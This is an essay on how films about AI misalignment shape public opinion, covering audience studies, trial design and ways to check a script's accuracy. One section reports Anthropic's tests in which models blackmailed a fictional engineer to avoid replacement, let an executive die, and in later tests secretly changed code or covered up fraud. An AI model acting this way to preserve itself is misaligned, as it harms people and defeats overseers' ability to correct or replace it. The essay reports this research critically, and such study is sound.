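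The larger survey is by Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. They began with focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas, who watched clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001*, *Her* and other films. Only one participant thought a doomsday scenario was realistic, and said it would look nothing like the ones in films. This participant expected a system that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another to "accidentally turn the world into ash" while trying to optimise some product. This describes misalignment fairly well, though the participant apparently didn't get the idea from the clips.

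Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. When asked what AI can do, 624 ticked "replace human jobs" and 228 ticked "take over the world". People who said they got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. Whether people considered entertainment's portrayal of AI realistic seemed to matter more. Those who did were 1.3 times more likely to think AI could take over the world, and less likely to think it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance.

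The 1.3 needs some care. In the published counts, 24 percent of the people who found the portrayals realistic believed in a takeover (108 of 455), compared with 19 percent of those who found them unrealistic (33 of 175). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The paper reports much stronger statistical significance, probably because its test also included people who took neither side on realism. The direction of any influence is also unclear. People may believe in a takeover because the films seemed realistic, or find the films realistic because they already believed in a takeover. The more recent *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (*New Media & Society*, 2026) compares news with entertainment, but it also reports only associations.

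### Ask, show, ask again

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about existential risks, recruited 350 Americans and showed each group of 50 a different news item about the danger of extinction from AI. The items came from The Economist, CNBC, CNN, *Time* and Fox News. Before and after seeing their item, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the chance that AI would cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

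All the averages went up. After the Economist item, 52 percent of the group added AI to their list or moved it higher, compared with about 30 percent after the Fox items. Average concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points. An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time* raised the average estimated likelihood of extinction by 11 percentage points, the most of any item.

Results like these are vulnerable to a demand effect, in which participants work out what the researchers hope to see and supply it. Suppose someone lists climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid, watches a report on how AI might wipe out humanity, and is then asked the same question again. They are likely to add AI, whether they have changed their mind, want to be helpful or just have the subject fresh in memory. Without a control group, the researchers could not separate these possibilities. If they had shown another 50 people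 a report about asteroids and mentions of asteroids had also risen sharply, they would have known to discount much of the rise for AI.

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, compared with roughly 58 percent for Fox News. This explanation is plausible and would matter to anyone choosing a presenter or distributor. But the items differed in content as well as outlet, and with groups of 50, the difference between the best and worst items is about 11 people. A better test would show people the same report under different outlets' logos.

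An earlier round, in December 2022, involved 500 American and Dutch participants. Videos raised awareness by about 5 percentage points more than articles did, but a fair comparison would need the same words in both formats, and this round also had no control group. The Observatory found that longer items tended to work better, with several exceptions. The videos in these studies were news items rather than stories, so they are closer to a segment of *The AI Doc* than to *Writing Doom*.

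### Fear, hope and a message about jobs

For her Oxford master's dissertation, which she summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors used them or because the systems got out of control. One article covered only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

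The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Nine percent of the frightening article's readers gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The frightening article also won the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, but the differences could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and had more faith that regulation would work, which may explain why it increased support for the agency as much as it did.

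These results bear on the disagreement between campaigners who want to scare people and filmmakers such as Suzy Shepherd, who find doom demotivating. They suggest that the right tone depends on the makers' aim. The fearful article raised readers' sense of danger, but the hopeful one built at least as much support for regulation. Both slightly increased readers' stated intention to read more about the subject or talk about it. The mixed article comes closest to *The AI Doc*, which also moves from fear to hope.

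Johanna acknowledges that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had trouble choosing her statistical methods. A commenter pointed out that, with only one article per emotion, something else about an article could have caused the difference. Of these experiments, hers is the closest in subject to alignment failure, since everyone given an article read about a system getting out of control. But each article also covered misuse, so the answers can't show which of the two worried readers.

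In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes. Participants saw four messages at a time on 15 screens and picked the most and least compelling on each. Jobs was the strongest theme, followed by children, and existential risk was the weakest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last for most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

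Forcing people to choose between messages is a good way to rank them, because people can't rate them all highly. But a ranking doesn't measure whether any message changed people's minds, and even the top one may have persuaded hardly anyone. Extinction may have come last here because people found jobs more pressing, even if the extinction message worried many of them. The result is therefore compatible with Johanna's experiment, in which a frightening article about extinction raised perceived risk.

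The ranking also has limited bearing on fiction. One message that took a storytelling approach, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that tangible risks work better than vivid but detached storytelling. However, that message was a single sentence, with no characters to care about. A film about misalignment can also be about jobs or children. *M3GAN*, for example, has both a badly specified goal and a child in danger. A writer who trusts this ranking could therefore keep the misalignment and choose stakes closer to everyday life than the end of the world.

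### Does catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Many critics of talk about extinction argue that it distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar concern about stories of superintelligence. One observed that a subject with wonderful stories is easy to talk about but isn't necessarily the greatest risk. If these critics and experts are right, a successful film about misalignment would draw attention away from other problems.

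Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024, two with Americans only and one with Americans and Britons. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, the harms it causes now, or its benefits, depending on their group. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing quality would not affect the results.

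As expected, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 and 0.25 points in the two experiments that used the same five-point scale. People in every group still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the experiment that included Britons, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 of a point lower on a ten-point scale, though this just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the large number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi then repeated the question with 4,800 Americans, their largest sample, and the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so a fall of more than 0.2 of a point looks unlikely. A small effect is still possible, but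 this result is evidence against a large one among individual readers.

A survey of 403 Americans by Travis M., in *Study Report*, for the website Clearer Thinking, found a similar result. Participants rated 16 worries about AI, from low-quality content to superintelligence. The ratings were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48 between any two worries, so a person who was worried about superintelligence also tended to be worried about deepfakes and scams. Part of this correlation may arise because some people give high ratings to everything.

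But part of the critics' argument is about institutions. A person can easily worry about two things at once, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a parliament has a limited number of days. An experiment with headlines can't show whether extinction displaces bias in news coverage or parliamentary debate. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Emma Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. An essay on LessWrong, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, concluded from the research that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is more than these experiments can establish. Topics do compete for time within a single film, and the minutes *The AI Doc* gave to extinction left less time to discuss problems such as fake nude pictures.

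### Eighty-nine people at Harvard

Of these studies, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested the material closest in length to a film. It surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares first gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counter-arguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

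Before and after the film, audience members chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median moved up a whole band, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, but this can happen when a few people near the middle change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

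People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 gave a lower estimate and none gave a higher one. The groups were small, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who has already heard an argument has less reason to change their mind on hearing it again. A film for people who know nothing about AI might therefore have more effect than one that mostly attracts readers of LessWrong.

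However, this audience was self-selected and very different from the general public. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. Only 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both questionnaires and could be matched, and those who left early or ignored the second one may have been less impressed.

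The study had no control group, and one of its authors gave the talk whose effect it measured. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after a talk that argued for it, even in an anonymous poll. They also report that people, especially newcomers, became more confident in their estimates, and interpret this as a sense of greater clarity. That may be right, but an hour with an eloquent speaker can make people feel that they understand a subject whether or not they do, and the questionnaire didn't test whether they could explain the argument.

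### A trial with three films

A randomized trial would fix most of these problems. Suppose researchers make two half-hour films of the ball-bearing factory story, one that presents it as a rebellion and one that starts with the engineer's two instructions. They also make a third film of the same length on a subject unrelated to AI, such as beekeeping. They recruit people who don't know what the study is about and randomly assign each person to one film. If the groups are large enough, they will contain similar numbers of people already worried about AI, science fiction fans and computer scientists, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards must come from the films.

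To limit demand effects, the researchers would ask about AI only after the film, and would mix those questions with others about food, transport and nature so that participants could not easily guess which ones mattered. They might send the questionnaire a day later as a separate survey. They should also analyse everyone in their assigned group, including people who stopped watching after ten minutes. If the accurate version bored sceptics and they were left out of the analysis, its remaining viewers would look more worried than the other groups even if the film had changed no minds.

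Concern is easy to measure, but understanding is harder to test. Viewers could explain in writing, in their own words, why the pallets were in the way, and markers who didn't know which film each person had seen would grade the answers. Because a viewer can repeat a line of dialogue without understanding it, the test should also include a case the factory film doesn't cover, such as the agent that learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Another question could ask whether an AI system must become conscious before it can be dangerous. The rebellion version might raise concern just as much as the accurate one while leading more people to answer yes.

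Viewers should answer the same questions again some weeks later, because an effect measured right after a film is probably near its peak, and none of the experiments above followed people for long enough to see how quickly it fades. The group that watched the beekeeping film would have to answer again too, because the news can change opinions in the meantime. Between the Existential Risk Observatory's two rounds, in December 2022 and April 2023, the share of new participants who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any material rose from 6.9 to 12.3 percent. (The Observatory calls this growth of 178 percent, but it is 78 percent.) Researchers testing a film over those months without a comparison group could have mistaken the effect of ChatGPT for the effect of the film.

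How many people would this take? For comparing the averages of two groups, a standard approximation is:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Because the formula divides by the square of d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

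The only available effect size is the 0.17 that Bingaman and colleagues found between a hopeful sentence and an alarming one. With that value, the formula gives about 543 people per group, or 1,630 for three films. If 30 percent don't return for the follow-up, the researchers need to start with about 2,330. A half-hour film should have a larger effect than a sentence, but part of it will have worn off by the follow-up. A trial of this size could detect an effect that was 0.34 on the night and had halved by then. If the effect started at 0.17 and halved, the researchers would need to start with about 9,300 people.

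Testing whether viewers understood a film would probably take far fewer participants. If 20 percent of one group and 35 percent of another could explain the pallets, about 135 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. Testing whether viewers act takes more people, because few do. The Siliconversations video about emailing representatives produced roughly one email for every 40 views, or 2.5 percent. Distinguishing that rate from 1 percent in a comparison group would take about 1,200 people per group.

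Such a trial would be inexpensive by filmmaking standards. At $12 an hour, paying 2,330 people to watch for half an hour would cost about $14,000. A two-group trial of *The AI Doc*, which lasts 104 minutes, would need about 1,550 people and $32,000. The follow-up and the researchers' time would add to both figures, but $32,000 is about 2 percent of what the makers of *Making God* have raised. A randomly chosen comparison group would make their planned before-and-after survey much more convincing.

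Random assignment includes people who would never have chosen the film, and they might react quite differently from people who would. Researchers could therefore start by asking all participants which of several films, including one about AI, they would most like to see, and later look separately at those who picked the AI film. The effect on that smaller group matters most for a cinema release, while the average over all participants is more useful for a film that schools might show to whole classes.

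Even this trial would miss the effect on people who never watch the film but hear others arguing about it. Such people seem to have changed after *The Day After* too. To measure this effect, a distributor could pick half of 40 similar towns at random for screenings, advertising and public debates, then survey residents in all 40, whether or not they had seen any of it. The survey would have to be considerably larger, because people in the same town influence one another and so provide much less information than the same number of people spread across the country. The distributor would also have to keep the film off streaming services until the survey was over.

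## How can makers check that a portrayal is accurate?

A trial can show whether viewers understood a film, but someone has to check separately whether the film was right, preferably at the script stage, when changes are easier to make. Asking "Is it accurate?" doesn't help much, because a film makes hundreds of claims and some matter far more than others. David Kirby, in *Scientists on the set*, calls the usual focus on scientific accuracy in fiction flawed, because a film makes accurate and inaccurate science look equally natural. The contest that *Writing Doom* won made accuracy one of its criteria, but a score for accuracy doesn't show a writer what to fix the way narrower questions do.

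### Five questions for a script

A writer can check whether a script gets the cause of the failure right by completing three sentences: people trained or told the system to do this, it did that instead, and this is why. The ball-bearing factory passes because the system was told to maximise output, it blocked the door, and it did so because a stoppage would have meant fewer bearings. If the third sentence needs "it became conscious" or "it turned evil", the script shows a villain rather than an alignment failure. It also helps if the AI's goal can be stated in a few words. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) groups *Colossus* with the film *I, Robot* and Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" because the machines in all three share the goal of ending conflict. It describes the *Terminator* series only as a massive AI that becomes self-aware and tries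 to destroy humanity, which doesn't explain why the AI does so.

Makers can check whether AI systems at the time the film is set could do what it shows. If the film is set in the present, the writer should be able to name a system that has done something similar and describe the conditions. Having an expert adviser does not guarantee accuracy on this point. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, advised Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The film's computer, HAL, could pass the Turing test "with ease", meaning that it could talk for a long time without revealing that it was a machine. No computer could do that in 2001, and none came close for about two more decades.

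Nobody knows how fast AI will progress, so makers can only aim for a pace that some informed people would defend. They can calculate the pace a plot assumes. Suppose that in the opening scene the AI can do jobs that take a person an hour, and by the end it can do a project that would take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. The length of job it can manage has doubled 11 times. If each doubling takes four months, the story needs 44 months. A story that takes six months assumes a doubling every 16 or 17 days, so the film should explain what sped up progress. *AI 2027* explains its acceleration by having each AI agent help build the next.

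The writer needs to check that the laboratory and the government behave as they would in reality, including who receives the first warning, whether that person can stop the system without asking anyone, and when an official hears about it. Writers can easily neglect these details because they aren't about the AI. But a film meant to build support for outside inspections makes claims about what inspectors could find and whom they could overrule, and an expert on neural networks may not know either of those things.

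Makers can check whether the film tells viewers what is documented, what is extrapolated and what is invented, because viewers can't work this out by looking. Kirby (2003), in *Science Consultants, Fictional Films, and Scientific Practice*, describes how Arthur Conan Doyle showed some magicians a reel of dinosaurs in 1922 without saying that it was test footage for *The Lost World*. A *New York Times* reporter wrote that if the dinosaurs were fakes, "they were masterpieces". Viewers can also mistake something real for a fake. A man watching *Contact* admired the radio telescopes in New Mexico as a special effect. In films about AI, the difference is even harder to see, because a line of text looks the same whether a model produced it or a screenwriter made it up.

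### Which mistakes matter

*2001* and its sequel got the date badly wrong, but their account of the failure, in which two reasonable orders conflict, still makes sense. A film can explain a failure correctly even if its setting is wrong, because the cause lies in how the system's goal relates to what people wanted, which can be the same in a boat race, a factory or a spaceship. Stuart Russell, who appeared in *Slaughterbots*, imagines an AI that fixes ocean acidity by using up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A chemist might dispute the quantity, but Russell's point about a badly chosen goal would still hold.

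The reverse combination, accurate details with a wrong explanation of the failure, is more dangerous. A production could film in a real data centre, with the right software on every monitor, and then have the system become conscious and hate everyone. The reviewer in Physics World's *Lights, camera, science*, a physicist who has advised on superhero films, was delighted that Robert Downey Jr solders correctly in *Iron Man*, though he supposed that nobody else applauded. Details like this help an audience believe what they are watching, even when the explanation of the failure is wrong.

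Makers can rank errors by what viewers would do differently if somebody corrected them. In *The Avengers*, a scientist asks for "spectrometers" as if there were only one kind, but viewers who learned otherwise would not act differently. Errors about cause are the most serious because they lead people to watch for the wrong thing, and errors about what has really happened are nearly as serious. Errors about pace matter a lot if the film is meant to build support for passing a law within a year, and much less if it is only meant to explain what specification gaming is.

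Scientists who advise on films sometimes rank errors this way. *Lab Coats in Hollywood*, a Times Higher Education review of Kirby's book on the subject, mentions a consultant who was happy to help with a film about Mars but objected to its ancient Martian race because it supported pseudoscience.

Makers can't rely on audiences to catch the worst mistakes. According to North Coast Journal's *Lab Coats in Hollywood*, Kirby found that people expect films to get widely known science right. Viewers would complain if a film put Paris in Italy, but hardly anyone knows how training gives a model its goals, so a wrong account can pass unnoticed. It may also last. Kirby cites the palaeontologist Kevin Padian, who found that an image of pterosaurs with bat-like wings became established without evidence, and concluded that a picture "need only be plausible, not accurate" to stick.

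### A test in which models threatened blackmail

One well-known experiment can be used to test all five questions. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, placed Claude Opus 4 inside a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, explains that the model learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers also encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, it threatened to expose the affair.

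Anthropic then tested 16 leading models from several companies in simulated scenarios, including this one. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a more extreme scenario, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of the models did so when the executive planned to replace them and opposed their goal. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived".

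These percentages describe how often a model blackmailed someone in a story written to make blackmail likely, not how often models do so in ordinary use. Anthropic said it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real situations usually offer other options. A model in an office might have complained to someone or asked for a delay.

The test still has some value even though it was contrived. A forum post called *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends such tests, and crash tests are contrived too. The models could make the threat, and did when the alternative was failure. According to the technology site The Decoder, telling them to let ethical principles guide every decision didn't stop the misbehaviour, and they acted mostly safely only when they faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. A film can therefore use the experiment fairly if it explains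 what the researchers did to get the result.

It is harder to establish why the models made the threat. Anthropic later offered an explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which prints some of the text that models produced beforehand. In that version, the company had given the AI the goal of serving American interests, and an executive called Kyle was about to have it wiped. The model wrote that being decommissioned "would permanently end that capability". It also wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but made the threat anyway. On this account, staying switched on was an instrumental goal, as keeping the line running was for the factory.

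But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4's behaviour was largely due to a gap in its training. Nearly all of its training in good behaviour had used ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. When given the emails, the model treated them as the opening of a dramatic story and acted the way it had learned an AI behaves in such stories, probably in large part from science fiction.

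Anthropic's researchers have some evidence for this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing somebody else. In another experiment, extra training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers don't mention fear in describing either result. But these are one company's experiments on its own models, and the researchers admit that they can't fully explain why some of their methods work.

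Later models did much better on these tests. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly zero. But Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and it misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. A low score can mean that a model behaves better in general or only that it has learned to behave well on this test.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes later simulations in which newer models from several companies secretly changed code or helped a user cover up fraud. The researchers were looking for such failures, and they warn against using the rates they found to rank models. A film released now would mislead viewers if it presented the blackmail result as current or implied that Anthropic had solved the whole problem.

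### "The machine did not want to die"

*The AI Doc* includes the blackmail story. According to gcoleman86, a viewer writing on Substack, a model learned that it would be shut down and replaced, found evidence of an affair and blackmailed the engineer responsible. Co-director Daniel Roher then sits in stunned silence. The Associated Press report published by WTOP refers to "generative AI blackmailing its programmers". Neither account mentions that the affair was made up or that the researchers had closed off the model's other options.

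The viewer summarizes the story as "The machine did not want to die." He correctly calls it a documented result from a company's internal test. But in his version, a machine with a survival instinct went looking for a real engineer's secret. In the experiment, the engineer was fictional, and the researchers had planted the secret in emails that the model was supposed to read.

"Did not want to die" has some basis, since the models took steps to avoid replacement. It is misleading when it suggests a fear of death, because the printed reasoning is about a job that the model could no longer do. The viewer also says that the machine learned from human data that survival is worth compromising your values for. He is about half right, because Anthropic thinks the model learned the behaviour from human writing, but it blames stories about AI, possibly including science fiction, more than people's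 own desire to live.

Some of this isn't the film's fault, because Kutasov and colleagues published their explanation six weeks after *The AI Doc* opened. We also can't tell from a retelling whether the film left something out or the viewer forgot it. The difference hardly matters for the makers, because this is what at least one attentive viewer took away. Viewers can learn how to feel about the test from a shot of a stunned director, but not how the test worked.

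### The same test as a scene

Two researchers at an AI company are working late, inventing an executive called Kyle at a fictional firm. In their scenario, Kyle has decided to wipe the firm's AI system tonight. One researcher types the email that gives the order. The other thinks Kyle needs a secret, so she writes that he is married and having an affair.

Then they remove the system's other options. A colleague who might have saved it has already argued with Kyle and lost, and the chief executive has approved the wipe. "So it can give up or get nasty," he says. She says that's the idea and presses Enter.

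Text on the screen shows the system's reasoning. Its job is to serve American interests, and it can't do that if Kyle wipes it. It notes that using the affair might count as blackmail, then uses it in a message to Kyle.

Makers can compare each detail in a scene with the study it is based on. Suppose two characters run a test 100 times, and the AI threatens Kyle, an invented person, in 96 of the runs. Makers can check both numbers and whether the scene makes clear that Kyle isn't real. They can also check that the dialogue doesn't present a guess about the AI's motive as a finding. If one character says the AI doesn't want to die, the other can point out that the AI's output gives a different reason, that it has a job to do, and that this may not be the real reason either.

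Some months later, they send the same emails to a newer model. The counter reaches 100 without a single threat to Kyle. The man picks up his coat, but she has opened a blank page and is inventing another person.

The scene should take about two minutes. Most of the suspense comes from the artificial limits, which a careless version would cut, because the audience watches two people set up the test and waits to see what the model does. The last shot also matters, because a newer model may have been trained on text about Kyle. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using models whose basic training ended before the test was published.

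The rates, the planted affair and the lack of alternatives are documented. The reasoning is too, although it may not come from the model that made threats 96% of the time. The two researchers, their late night and the exact number of runs are invented. The ending extrapolates slightly by suggesting that the newer model might misbehave if given a different story, as other models have. A two-sentence caption could explain most of this.

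### What a consultant can and can't do

Scientists have advised on fiction films for more than a century. Kirby found 101 films with science consultants between 1914 and 2001, and thought he had probably missed some. In the United States, the National Academy of Sciences now runs the Science and Entertainment Exchange, which introduces researchers to film and television makers.

Filmmakers don't have to follow a consultant's advice. For *Deep Impact* (1998), about a comet heading for Earth, the filmmakers assembled a team of scientists and used most of their suggestions. Michael Bay mostly ignored his adviser on *Armageddon*, an asteroid film from the same year. Jennifer Ouellette, who spent two years at the Exchange, writes in Scientific American's *Prime Suspect* that filmmakers rarely pay consultants and often call them too late. One director told his adviser at the end of a meeting that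 it would have been really helpful four weeks earlier. The script of *The Avengers* changed dramatically after a physicist advised Marvel at an early stage, and the physicist never heard about the rewrites.

Rewrites are the main threat to accuracy in a film about misalignment. A consultant may approve a first draft in which the AI blocks a door to protect its output. A later draft may then give the AI a speech about freedom for the sake of the third act, with the consultant still named in the credits. It would help if the makers agreed at the start to show the consultant the outline, the shooting script and a rough cut, even if the consultant has no power to change them.

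Secrecy makes wider review difficult. When Ouellette arranged for five scientists to read the script of *TRON: Legacy*, assistants brought each scientist a copy with the reader's name on every page, waited in the office while the scientist read it, and took it away. The makers of a studio thriller can probably arrange for three or four readers on those terms. Makers of online videos can post a draft and ask anybody to criticise it.

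Several expert reviewers are better than one, especially if they disagree. *The Boys from Brazil* (1978) had a single science consultant, the biologist Derek Bromhall, and it presented his preferred method of cloning as the only one, although biologists were still arguing about it. In the 1920s and 1930s, palaeontologists disputed how many fingers *Tyrannosaurus rex* had. Barnum Brown, who advised the makers of *King Kong*, was sure that it had three, so the film's tyrannosaur has three fingers instead of the correct two.

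Advisers may also have something to gain from a film. Kirby notes that all the consultants on the two impact films had a stake in the debate about dangerous asteroids and comets, and that many hoped the publicity would bring in research money. An AI company's employee may want the company's precautions to look impressive, and a campaigner may want the danger to look close. Both can still know a great deal, so a sensible panel for a misalignment script might include one of each, along with a researcher who thinks the scenario unlikely.

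The makers should put the five questions to each reader separately, before the readers can agree on a compromise. Researchers who disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive in five years or fifty may well agree that an AI needn't be conscious to be dangerous. If all of them reject the script's explanation of why the AI fails, the writer has a serious problem. If they disagree only about how fast events would unfold, the writer can choose one view and give the other to a character. When the experts on *Deep Impact* disagreed about what the surface of a comet looks like, the filmmakers took the more dramatic answer. That did little harm in a film about a comet, but it is riskier in a film about AI because the most dramatic answer will usually be the fastest takeover.

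Ouellette advises that scientists who object to part of a story should offer an alternative that suits it. Stuart Russell once received a request that would be hard to answer this way. In NZ Herald's *Artificial intelligence*, he says that a film director who thought there was too much doom and gloom wanted him as a consultant, to work out how the human characters could beat a superintelligence. Russell believes that people would be as powerless against machines that really were more intelligent and had the wrong objectives as chess players are against the best programs.

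A consultant can't honestly defend that final battle, but can suggest other ways for the humans to win. Russell wants developers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they ask before they act and let people switch them off. The film's heroes could fight for that design, against a deadline and a cheaper rival. The AI could also be only somewhat cleverer than people, or clever in some ways and hopeless in others, which would give the humans a fair chance. Both ideas would change the premise, so the director would need to hear them before writing the battle.

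### Sources, screenings and dates

Once a film is out, a list of sources lets viewers check it. Several entries in the Future of Life Institute's contest came with one. A series of imaginary magazine covers from the future had descriptions and works cited, and a short story about four scientists had footnotes, which one judge loved "for credibility". But footnotes can make a work look credible whether or not they support what it says. A more useful companion page would go through the main scenes, mark each claim as documented, extrapolated or invented, link to the evidence and include the best objection. The film itself should still include anything viewers need to avoid being misled.

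Studios already use test screenings to learn whether people liked the ending, and makers can also use them to check what viewers believe afterwards. The producer of *The AI Doc* who reported that his father had understood the film could have asked him whether the engineer in the blackmail story was a real person, what else the AI could have done, why it made the threat, and whether a model released this year would do the same. If viewers answer that the machine was afraid, the scene needs work, even if they enjoyed it.

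A test screening can be small. If 15 percent of the eventual audience would misunderstand a particular point, the chance that at least one of 20 randomly chosen viewers misunderstands it is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96 percent. With five viewers, it is only 56 percent. A screening for 20 people will probably reveal the misunderstanding in time to re-edit, though it can't show how common the misunderstanding is. The viewers shouldn't be the makers' friends, because friends have usually heard the explanation already.

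The easiest precaution is to include dates. A caption such as "Test carried out in 2025" stays true after the models change. A documentary's narrator can say "in the spring of 2025, most of the time" instead of the unqualified "AI blackmails people". In fiction, the writer can leave the year out. If the plot depends on a forecast, the companion page should record when the forecast was made.

### When fidelity kills a story

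Filmmakers can reasonably reply that accuracy can ruin a story. When the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson complained about the night sky in *Titanic*, its director, James Cameron, answered sarcastically. Ouellette imagines the director of *The Avengers* replying just as sarcastically that his film made only a billion dollars in its first month, and wondering how much more it would have made with better jargon. DW describes a "rule of cool", under which entertainment usually matters more than plausibility. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Lab Coats in Hollywood*, Kirby thinks filmmakers will use science only if it helps them get what they want.

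The reply holds for much of the detail that researchers would like to add. A faithful film about the blackmail test would follow people who spend months comparing sets of training data. That would be tedious to watch, so reducing those months to one cut is a fair simplification. Filmmakers can also fairly leave out confidence intervals, job titles and most of the meetings. If a character qualifies every sentence, the audience will stop listening before the character reaches the point.

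It holds less well for the cause of the failure, which often takes no longer to get right than to get wrong. The factory needs one extra minute. Sometimes accurate science improves the picture. Physicists who advised on *Angels & Demons* worked out that an antimatter bomb should produce two explosions, because the first would push the air away and the air would then rush back in. The filmmakers put this on screen, and Ouellette thought it looked awesome. *The Martian*, which had help from NASA, won praise for its accuracy, although the storm that strands its hero is far too strong for the thin air of Mars. The rest of the plot depends on the science of whether he can grow food and make water.

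The two impact films of 1998 suggest that a sloppy film can raise an alarm as well as a careful one. *Armageddon* was full of bad science, while *Deep Impact* had taken its advisers seriously, but a British MP and the country's science minister credited both with helping to win support for a government task force on asteroids. This is not strong evidence, since it relies on politicians' own explanations of a success.

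Asteroids are an easier subject, though. Both films correctly showed that the danger is a large object hitting the Earth, and anyone who understands that will see the point of searching the sky. A viewer of *Armageddon* could be wrong about everything else and still support the right policy. But a viewer who believes that AI becomes dangerous by becoming conscious might support a ban on conscious machines, which would not apply to the control system in the ball-bearing factory.

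## Could these films do harm?

Even an accurate film could do harm. Critics worry that viewers will give up, that they will laugh, that AI companies will profit from the publicity, and that AI systems will learn from the script. Films about nuclear war and climate change raised versions of the first three worries, but the last is specific to AI.

### Why bother?

Someone who believes a danger is serious can try to reduce it or try to feel less afraid. If a film has just shown that every plan fails, only the second option is left, and the easiest way to do that is to stop thinking about the subject. Films about superintelligence are especially prone to this problem, because they often argue that the AI would foresee whatever people tried. *Writing Doom*, for example, spends most of its length rejecting remedies. The people Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed felt less able to make a difference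 after watching *The Day After*. In the survey Powell describes, despair was associated with less interest in politics.

The best reply to the worry about resignation is that it reduces action only among people who would otherwise have acted. Suppose 2 of every 100 viewers would have written to a politician about AI anyway. If the film makes both of them give up but prompts 4 others to write, it still leads to 2 more letters. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents also intended to do more about nuclear war, so a film can apparently produce resignation and an intention to act at the same time. In Johanna's experiment, a frightening article increased support for regulation about as much as a hopeful one, though two hours of film may depress people more than a few minutes of reading.

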